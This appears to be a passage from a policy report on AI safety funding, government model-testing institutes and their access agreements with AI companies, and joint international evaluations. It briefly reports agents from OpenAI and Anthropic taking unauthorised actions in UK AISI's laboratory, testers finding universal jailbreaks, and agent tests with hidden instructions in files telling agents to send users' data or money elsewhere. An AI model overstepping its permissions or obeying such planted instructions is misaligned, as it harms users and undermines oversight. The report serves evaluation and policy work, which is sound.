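The innovation test is a more definite problem. Applicants had to show that their work was original and went beyond small improvements, and a proposal that failed any of the five tests could not win. A team that wanted to repeat an important experiment exactly would therefore have struggled to get funding. UK AISI could set aside a small part of a future round for replications and drop the innovation test for them.

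### AI companies as funders

The companies that help fund the Alignment Project have a stake in its results. Research it funds might show that a company's preferred safety method does not work, or that its models should not be on sale yet. Companies could influence the research by steering money away from such questions or by delaying publication. Researchers' hopes of another grant could also influence their work.

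OpenAI addressed the first concern in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, saying that its $7.5 million did not influence selection and would fund more of the projects that had already passed review. The dates make this plausible, since UK AISI planned to tell applicants the result by 19 November 2025, three months before OpenAI's contribution became public. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had joined at the start. The fund's rules let every member score applications by its own criteria, and UK AISI's guidance for applicants makes no exception for the companies.

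UK AISI said in the documents that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but it didn't explain there how it would handle any it found. The staff member who helps a team improve its proposal can't sit on the final panel. This rule prevents people from judging proposals they helped to write, but it doesn't address the companies' interests.

It also needs such a rule for its advisers. Bengio advises the fund and founded LawZero, which won a grant. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that another adviser, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board. Neither fact shows that anyone acted improperly, and the fund's advisers may have had no say over individual grants. Publishing which advisers recused themselves from which decisions would easily settle the question.

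Researchers own what they produce, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence to use it and let others use it. This is mostly an advantage, because a safety method does little good if the companies that train AI models can't use it. The researchers' right to publish is less secure. UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and advised them to check the funder's requirements before sharing results. A better rule would let researchers publish without a company's approval, after a short delay if the results could help an attacker.

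There is also a good argument for taking the money. At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI*, as he left the institute, that companies' safety teams tend to pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies. He blamed groupthink, shared preferences and the pull towards work that only a company can do. OpenAI gave a similar reason for its grant, saying that outside teams should explore ideas that may not fit any company's plans. Company money can therefore widen the range of research if the company has no say in how the fund spends it. Companies that score proposals may favour the strategies their own staff prefer.

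### Shared statements of priorities

Two international documents could help funders coordinate without pooling their money. One, the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, came out of an April 2025 conference in Singapore, where researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, discussed and revised a draft. It groups research into three areas: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after release.

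The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Bengio chairs it, governments nominate an advisory panel, and UK AISI provides the secretariat. More than 100 experts produced the second edition, published in February 2026, and they stressed how uncertain the risks still are, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* noted.

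CIFAR used an earlier edition of the report to choose its first topics, which is the clearest case of influence on a funder. However, CIFAR's programme was new, so this does not show that the report changed its plans. The British government cited the 2025 edition when it launched the Alignment Project, but only as evidence that AI was advancing quickly. No funder is publicly known to have changed its plans because of the 2026 edition or the Singapore Consensus.

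Both documents are probably too broad to change many decisions. A funder can describe almost any safety project as work on building, assessing or controlling AI systems, so it can agree with the Singapore Consensus without dropping any of its projects. The documents would be more useful for dividing work if they listed who already funds each subject and roughly how much they spend. A funder could then see whether a subject had ten teams working on it or none.

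Some of the same people are also involved in several of these projects. Bengio helped organise the Singapore conference, chaired the report and has advised the Alignment Project. If the report, the consensus and a funder's board all favour the same subject, that may be partly because the same person contributed to all three. A funder should give such agreement less weight than three independent opinions.

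## Agreements with AI companies on model access and confidential findings

Grants can fund research, such as a mathematician's study of debate, but only a company can give anyone access to a model it hasn't released. British and American government testers share much of what they learn only with the company and other officials.

### One exchange from start to finish

Anthropic, for example, gives only approved partners in Project Glasswing access to its Mythos models because the models are so capable at cyberattacks. It formed the group so that defenders could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

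UK AISI has voluntary agreements with the main developers and receives models before release, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. In return, each company has its model searched for flaws by people who know what attackers are trying to do, and it can tell customers and ministers that a government body has tested the model.

UK AISI ran Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, through its 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. More attempts would narrow that range, but a university without access to the model can't run them.

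The institute then reports to the company in private, because attackers could use a way around a safeguard until the company fixes it. The company can choose to mention the findings in its system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. Transformer found that Anthropic's card for Mythos and its sister model Fable listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 did the same.

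Finally, the institute may publish findings itself. It released its cyber results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August it described unauthorised actions that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken in its laboratory.

CAISI seems to have tested a model from the same family in June, days before Anthropic took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, but Transformer found no vulnerabilities credited to CAISI in either company's card. CAISI may have found nothing, or it may have told only the company and the security agencies. Outside researchers can't tell which, or how hard CAISI searched, so they don't know whether to search the same areas or look elsewhere.

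### What the British agreements cover

Google DeepMind has agreed to joint research with UK AISI as well as testing. In December 2025 it announced a research partnership under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement that usually has no legal force. The company said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations would publish joint reports. The subjects of these reports included how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how a model can harm people's wellbeing while following their instructions, and how AI might affect the economy.

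Government has little natural advantage over universities in the last two subjects, but access to a company's models and data could give it one. The partnership also lets the institute's researchers work for months with the people who built the model, which is impossible in a short test before release. The drawback is that the institute will sometimes have to judge models made by its own co-authors.

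On the day the British government renamed the institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. A government that hopes for a company's help with growth has a reason to keep criticism of that company's models quiet. UK AISI's August post about badly behaved agents is some evidence that it can still criticise its partners in public.

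Another way to publish confidential work is to pool it. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests, including searches for universal jailbreaks, which are general ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, and protection varied between companies.

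The headline findings leave out which companies did worse. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want that information, as would a university team deciding whose safeguards to study. But pooling the results probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and outsiders can still learn from them that safeguards are getting harder to break.

### What the American agreements cover

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that these partnerships were still running (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

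That month CAISI signed agreements with three more companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as related research. The 2024 agreements also provided for tests before and after release, so the renegotiation probably changed the purpose of the work more than the method.

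CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* relays the figure from NIST. The figure is hard to interpret because 40 evaluations could mean ten models tested for four dangers each or 40 models tested once. The count also doesn't show how long the testers had or how often a company changed a model because of the testers' findings.

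The UK's AISI publishes findings on some named models and shares much more with companies, while most of the US CAISI's findings now go only to officials and the companies.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to the law firm McDermott's summary, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities. The agencies also had to set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for companies that make such models.

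Under the framework, the government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before the company gives it to other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14.

The length of the government's testing period affects everyone who has to wait for it to end. Suppose a company finishes a model 40 days before its planned launch. If the government uses all 30 days, other testers have ten. A 14-day limit would have left them 26. With a 90-day limit, the company would have had to postpone its launch by 50 days for the government to finish.

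Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* says the order explicitly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement. A company can therefore refuse. But *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that refusing may be unwise for a company that wants government contracts. It also notes that ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply. A company that knows the government can do this may not feel free to turn down a request.

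RUSI mainly objects to the secrecy of the rules. The EU's AI Office can also demand information and evaluate models, but under a published law. The American threshold is classified, so outside researchers can't tell which models will go through the process or why. RUSI adds that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access, despite its published powers, because it is a regulator.

The White House has excluded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the voluntary testing, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Universities can test these models without anyone's permission, but only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back.

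### Why CAISI stopped publishing

The order also appears to explain why CAISI's assessments disappeared. A Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing them while agencies carried out the order. It also reported that White House officials had told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter, and the White House spokeswoman's quoted reply addressed neither.

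Politicians from both parties have since treated the halt as real. At the end of June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, calling for CAISI to resume publishing research on frontier AI models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the block on reports and the removal of documents about the agreements. In November, ABC News still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

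There is good evidence for the halt, but the account of who ordered it and why rests on unnamed sources. The 60 days for designing the framework ended around 1 August. If the halt was meant to last only until then, it has continued after the original reason for it ended.

Some findings have still become public. Khanna's letter quotes a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The evaluation, by CAISI and UK AISI, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Joint projects may therefore be one way for CAISI's work to reach other researchers.

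### The autumn 2026 dispute

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI first, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

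UK AISI later confirmed, in a letter published that month, that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not publicly explain why. The Financial Times reported that unnamed British officials feared a wider turn towards protectionism.

The institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 is more likely to have resulted from a general restriction on foreign access than from Anthropic punishing it for its August post. The timing is consistent with punishment, but every foreign organisation was excluded. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also lacked Mythos 5.1 and began testing the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks.

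In the House of Commons, the Liberal Democrat leader Sir Ed Davey asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the missing model. Burnham replied about AI's risks and benefits in general, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release a week earlier, so at that point Mythos 5.1 could still have been an exception.

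On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that unnamed people traced the request to Cairncross's office, and that a senior US official told Politico "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

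A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply. Officials on both sides had therefore acknowledged the request, but only anonymously.

Bloomberg called this a change in American policy, while the US official said it was nothing new. The test of GPT-6 Astra is consistent with either account, since American testers may have gone first. The reported request was for a delay rather than a permanent ban. But if UK AISI did not have the three new models by 22 September, it had missed its chance to test them before launch.

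On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American companies could again share models with UK AISI before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, repeated the claim. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters when the story was published.

The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said publicly that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. But Google makes Argon, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list all the other models, so we don't know whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

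Narayan was confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but he said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Relying on another institute's access

If UK AISI can't get access to a model, it could ask CAISI for its results. That would help, but a report covers only what its testers chose to examine. UK AISI's testers noticed unauthorised actions by agents because they could observe the agents directly. If they had received only a report of cyberattack scores, they would not have learned of this behaviour or been able to look for it.

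CAISI is also a weak substitute on present evidence. It is much smaller, and the companies credited it with no findings in their cards. The cards may understate its work, since a company can't publish a classified finding. But a British official who receives only part of CAISI's results can't know what is missing.

The United States also loses when the British institute is excluded. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and pointed out that UK AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If the two institutes would make different mistakes, American officials lose a useful check on their own tests. UK AISI still depends on companies more than they depend on it, because it needs their models to run tests and they can launch without its results.

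Countries that rely on British findings are in an even weaker position. If the Canadian institute planned its work around UK AISI's tests of American models, a single request from Washington could leave both countries without results, even if Canada had done nothing to provoke it. Getting results from several institutes would not help if they all depended on the same permission.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects such restrictions to grow. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The reported reversal in October is evidence against the strongest version of this forecast, but one month of renewed access is weak evidence about the next two years.

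Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wants governments to make independent testing mandatory. A British requirement could help with products sold in Britain. It would have done little about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering the model to anyone outside the United States, and Britain can't make testing a condition of sale for a product that isn't sold there. The requirement might also lead companies to launch later in Britain, though the size of the market would limit the delay.

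In late November 2026, Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies can still decline the offer.

### Sharing between companies

A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, so companies also have reason to warn each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or attack models, and dangerous abilities that models have.

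For example, if one member found a phrase that made its chatbot give instructions for making a nerve agent, it could warn the others before attackers tried the phrase on their models. This could also save the other safety teams from having to find the phrase themselves. Each company would still have to test its own models, because a phrase that works on one may fail on another.

The agreement is in place, but outsiders can't see how much the members share. The members compete, so a company may hesitate to reveal a weakness that a rival could mention to customers. Competition law also limits what they can agree on. Warning each other about an attack should be legally safe, but jointly deciding when to release products would not be. Because the agreement is only between the members, a university working on the same weakness may hear nothing until one of them publishes.

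The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a wider channel, an AI information-sharing and analysis centre. American banks, power companies and other industries already use such centres to warn each other about cyberattacks. The new centre would pass information about AI security threats to organisations that run critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office.

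The plan gave no opening date, so the centre is best treated as a proposal. It could fill a gap, because an electricity company has no seat in the Frontier Model Forum but may be the target of an attack that a member has discovered. It would help academics less unless they could join or receive its warnings.

In October 2026 the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. The government could learn from these reports what has already gone wrong, but they would not necessarily include weaknesses that testers found before anyone exploited them.

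### How much needs to stay secret

The case for confidentiality depends on the type of information. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Information | Case for secrecy | When outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a weapon | Very strong | Never |
| A working way around a safeguard | Strong until the company fixes it | After the fix, with details removed if similar attacks still work |
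| How the company built the model | Strong, because rivals could copy it | Only if the company agrees |
| Conversations between testers and company staff | Moderate, because people speak more freely in private | Rarely, since the conclusions matter more |
| The testers' main conclusions | Weak once the public has the model | At release or soon afterwards |
| Dates, model version, and whether safeguards were on | Weak | At release |

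Companies would share less without some confidentiality. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard fails in a certain language might tell a government tester in a private call, so that the tester can check that language first instead of searching at random. The engineer wouldn't do so if the remark could appear in a newspaper. This is a good reason to keep the conversation confidential, but a much weaker one for withholding the test result, which the engineer doesn't control.

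Software security researchers commonly compromise between secrecy and publication by giving a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw before they publish it. The delay protects users at first, and the deadline puts pressure on a slow company. This practice would need some changes for AI models, because a company may block one harmful prompt without fixing the weakness behind it. The institute could publish the type of weakness after 90 days and keep the exact prompts private.

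When findings are kept confidential, other teams may repeat the same work. This wastes far more effort when the finding comes from a laboratory study with volunteers, which may take months to repeat, than when it is a jailbreak that another team could find in a day.

Confidentiality also makes companies' claims hard to check. A company may truthfully say that it fixed every flaw the government found, even if the testers had only two days and could have missed many others. To judge such a claim, outsiders need to know how hard the testers looked and how many flaws probably remain.

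Two teams' private findings can help answer the second question. Suppose UK AISI finds ten flaws in a model's safeguards, CAISI finds eight, and four appear on both lists. UK AISI found half of the flaws on CAISI's list, so it may have found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of about 20. The teams have found 14 different flaws between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

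The estimate assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. If both teams mostly found the easy ones, more than six probably remain. Nobody can make even this rough estimate without comparing the two lists, and the company may be the only organisation that has both. It could publish just the three numbers (ten, eight and four) without revealing the flaws.

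Dependence on companies' goodwill is harder to fix. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to soften its findings about the current one. It could reduce this pressure by agreeing on publication terms before it receives a model. For example, the company could have a week to remove trade secrets and dangerous details, but no power to change the conclusions. If every company accepted the same terms, none would look unusually secretive or exposed.

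RUSI argues that without a common standard for access, each company negotiates alone and a government can pressure them one at a time. Companies could cite a shared standard when resisting that pressure. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and it would be useful for these to include minimum terms for access and publication.

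## Shared software, joint tests and information exchange between national institutes

Governments can share testing software much more easily than they can share access to an unreleased model, because the software need not contain a company's secrets. In April 2024, UK AISI published Inspect, the framework it uses for its own tests, under a licence that lets anyone use and change it for free.

### What Inspect does

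Suppose an institute wants to test whether an AI agent will help with fraud. Its staff need a program that sends hundreds of tasks to the model, handles connection failures, gives the agent a simulated email account, blocks its access to the real internet, grades what it does and saves a record. A team studying cyberattacks needs nearly the same program. Inspect provides the parts both teams need, so they can spend their time on the tasks.

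An Inspect user supplies three main components, according to VIPS's teaching page *Inspect AI*: a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the tasks, usually with the correct answers. The solver sets out how the model should attempt them, for example in a single reply or in many steps with tools. The scorer sets out how to grade the result, for example by comparing it with the correct answer or using a second AI model to judge it. The user also names the model to test. Inspect then runs the tasks and saves a log, which the user can open in a web-based viewer described in the OECD's *Inspect* catalogue entry. To test another model, the user changes only the name.

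By May 2026, Inspect included more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to the UK AI Security Institute's package page, *inspect-ai 0.3.224*. The institute also says that more than 240 people have contributed to the code and that other government institutions use it.

The institute that develops Inspect has an interest in promoting it, so a user's decision to switch is better evidence that it saves work. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had already run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* announced that the evaluator would drop that framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and listed "avoiding duplication of effort" among the reasons. If ten institutes would each need an engineer for six months to write such a program, sharing one saves four and a half years of work, minus the time people spend learning to use it.

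### Why some tests stay private

UK AISI also shares test questions, although it held back some of the tasks in AgentHarm, its set of tests for AI agents. Other institutes have reused the public part. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which the International Network took 32 tasks from AgentHarm, about a fifth of those it gave each agent in each language. Outsiders can also inspect public tasks and point out mistakes.

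The drawback of public tasks is that a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the public tasks but only 60% of equally difficult private ones. It has probably learned to refuse the public tasks in particular. An institute with only the public tasks would report 90%, although 60% is the better guide to how the model will treat a new request.

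Private tests also lose value as their questions become known. A closed model usually runs on its developer's computers, so each test gives the company a chance to see the questions. Copies held by other institutes can leak. An institute can run its private test for a partner and send only the score, but then the partner can't check the questions. Letting one other institute inspect them would be a reasonable compromise.

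### A fault that three institutes found together

In October and November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes gave the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the same school maths problems. All three first showed it eight worked examples, and two used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

To find out why Singapore's score was lower, the teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, 2024). Their programs differed in how much text they let the model write and in how they picked the final answer out of its reply. A program that cuts the model off before it states its answer will mark correct reasoning as wrong. After the teams fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

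Repeating the test exposed a measurement fault because the teams had not all run it the same way. They had even used two different frameworks, Inspect and the Singaporean open-source toolkit Moonshot. If all three teams had used the faulty settings, they would probably have agreed on a result of about 90% and missed the fault.

A fault in Inspect could mislead every institute that uses it. More people are likely to notice a fault in popular software, and everyone can install the correction. Even so, when a result could affect a company's decision to release a model, a second institute should repeat at least part of the test with different software.

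The same three teams also got different scores on a reading test, this time because they prompted the model differently. The British team gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and it scored 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked the model to reason step by step, spent more time improving the instructions, and got 82.7. All three scores are valid, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one is closer to what the model can do, which matters more if the test is about a dangerous ability.

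The British and American institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. These tests required the companies' permission, which the Network did not need to test an open model.

### Later exercises in more languages

The Network's pilot was the first of three joint exercises. The table leaves out a smaller cybersecurity exercise that ran alongside the second.

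| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maths, reading and general questions in 14 languages | Safeguards in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and cyberattacks |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two for each subject, not named |
| Who ran them | The United States, Britain and Singapore | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office for cyberattacks |

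In the second exercise, nine institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The institutes translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. The full English set had 699 prompts, covering violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's instructions. Singapore ran the prompts on both models. A third AI model judged each reply, and then staff at the institutes judged the replies too.

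People accepted 85.1% of one model's replies on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, especially against attempts to override the model's instructions. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other. An institute that tested only in English would therefore have underestimated some dangers and overestimated others.

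The AI judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on less than 5% in four other languages. On one set of prompts, the Japanese team found 111 of 800 replies unacceptable. The AI judge caught only 52 of those and never rejected a reply that the team had accepted, so its errors on this set were all too lenient. The team could see the judge's verdicts while making its own, which may have increased agreement between them.

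Most disagreements arose when a model gave a warning and then helped anyway. For example, a user had a named person's hair and asked whether it could be DNA tested. The model explained what the test would need and advised talking to a lawyer. The AI judge accepted the reply because it contained a warning, while the human reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

Vij and colleagues also ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. The repeat runs were useful because they made luck a less likely explanation for the result, but another run with the same AI judge would tend to miss the same unacceptable replies, a weakness that human reviewers found.

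Some differences reflect national law rather than mistakes, and a single international score would hide them. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the replies by how they would affect Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The request was harmless in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

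### Testing agents together

The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. In the part on fraud and data leaks, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file storage. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, and an agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to someone else, and an agent passed by ignoring it. In a third kind of task, the request was vague enough that careless handling could leak data, and a safe agent would ask for clarification.

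One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Both rates were much lower than in the earlier exercise, but Seah and colleagues warn against comparing them closely because the models, tasks and subjects had all changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two AI judges disagreed with people about 23% and 28% of the time on average and were usually too lenient.

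Some disagreements began with the first step in the instructions, which required the AI judge to decide whether a task was malicious before grading the agent's response, although the testers already knew the answer. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as benign. The French team wrote instructions without this step and tried them in one full run, but only as a proof of concept.

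In the cyberattack tests, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking challenges, mostly with ten attempts at each. The uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The models solved almost no extra challenges when they could process 5 million tokens (pieces of words) instead of 2.5 million. Later testers of similar models could therefore halve the number of attempts or the token limit, though a more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens.

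For 40 of these challenges, all three institutes used the same version of the software, which CAISI had written, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. When staff read the records of what the agents had done, they found faults in the test environment, such as missing files, on 13% to 40% of the tasks that the agents failed. Running the same challenges at a fourth institute would not have revealed these faults. The agents could still have solved those tasks in other ways, but the published scores may be too low.

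Seah and colleagues found that the model they call E did worse when testers made its replies more random, while model F hardly changed. UK AISI's web summary mistakenly reverses these results. The full report is the safer guide for anyone planning a test, because it also explains the difference by the models' other settings.

### The Network since the change of name

The Network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It took its present name at a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the members also narrowed the Network's work to the science of evaluation.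 The coordinator can arrange meetings and propose work, but its published role does not include telling another country's institute what to test.

As of November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) had found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The main product of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in 2026 was *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for independent evaluators published in July.

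Much of the advice would have prevented problems in the joint exercises. Evaluators should keep complete records of what a model received and wrote, note its exact version and settings, start with a small trial, and compare an AI judge's ratings with human ratings on a sample of replies. They should also use separate questions for improving a test and for the final score. The Network suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. For a set of 156 tasks, like the one in the fraud exercise, that is only 31 to 47 tasks. A single task would then move the score by two or three percentage points, which gives small institutes a good reason to pool their questions.

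The Network tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This might have caught Singapore's low maths score sooner, but it risks biasing the results, because testers who look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. The Network also advises reading samples of the model's replies, which testers can do whatever the score.

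The guidance covers only automated tests already written by others. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, judgements by subject experts, and studies of whether people do better with AI help than without it. These are harder to standardise, and governments most need their own institutes for several of them. The document will save new evaluators time on basic work, but it does little to help countries divide the harder tests between them.

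### Agreements between two governments

Members also cooperate in pairs. Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia in May 2026 and renewed its partnership with Canada that October. Agreements like these can help by setting up staff exchanges, coordinated tests and channels for sensitive reports.

Britain and Canada could use the Five Eyes channel in the Canadian renewal to share a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, which the Network could not put in a public report. Australia is also a Five Eyes member, so Britain could in principle share such methods with it the same way.

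For coordinated tests, Australia is probably a more useful partner than Canada at present. It ran models itself in both of the later joint exercises. For the second, it drew on researchers at CSIRO's Data61, a government research group (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, and in June 2026 Canada was still recruiting a head for its testing laboratory.

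Canada may therefore have more to gain from a staff exchange. The pilot teams had to meet weekly, share code and read the logs together to explain one maths score. A Canadian engineer who spent six months in London would learn to spot the kind of fault behind that score, which is hard to learn from a report. Canada would lose that engineer's work at home, which matters a lot to a small laboratory, so the exchange makes most sense before the laboratory begins regular testing.

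Neither agreement can guarantee that American companies will supply their models. Britain reportedly lost early access in autumn 2026, which would have left it with less to share with both partners.

### Should countries specialise?

Araujo and colleagues proposed that institutes specialise according to national strengths. Languages look like the easiest way to divide the work, since Japan can judge Japanese replies better than Britain can, and Kenya has the same advantage in Kiswahili. But languages don't match national borders neatly. Canada handled Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu because its staff included people who spoke them. The Network tested Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, and the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

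Adan and colleagues argue that every participant in a joint exercise, including those that contribute language expertise, should have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They examined what each institute did in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's role grew from judging Kiswahili replies to writing ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and used its own scoring framework.

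Having Singapore run everything made the results easier to compare, and equipping ten institutes to do the same work could be wasteful. The documents also don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. The better argument for change is that a Kiswahili speaker could try a different judge or rewrite a misleading task as soon as the results looked wrong. Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing equipment of its own. Enough computing time to repeat its own ten tasks would cost far less than a full testing centre.

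Research on the semiconductor supply chain would be easier to divide among national institutes, because it doesn't require access to unreleased models. Japan has companies and officials who know the industry, but they also have an interest in the conclusions. If Japanese researchers found that new export controls would do little for safety, a country without a chip industry should check the finding before relying on it.

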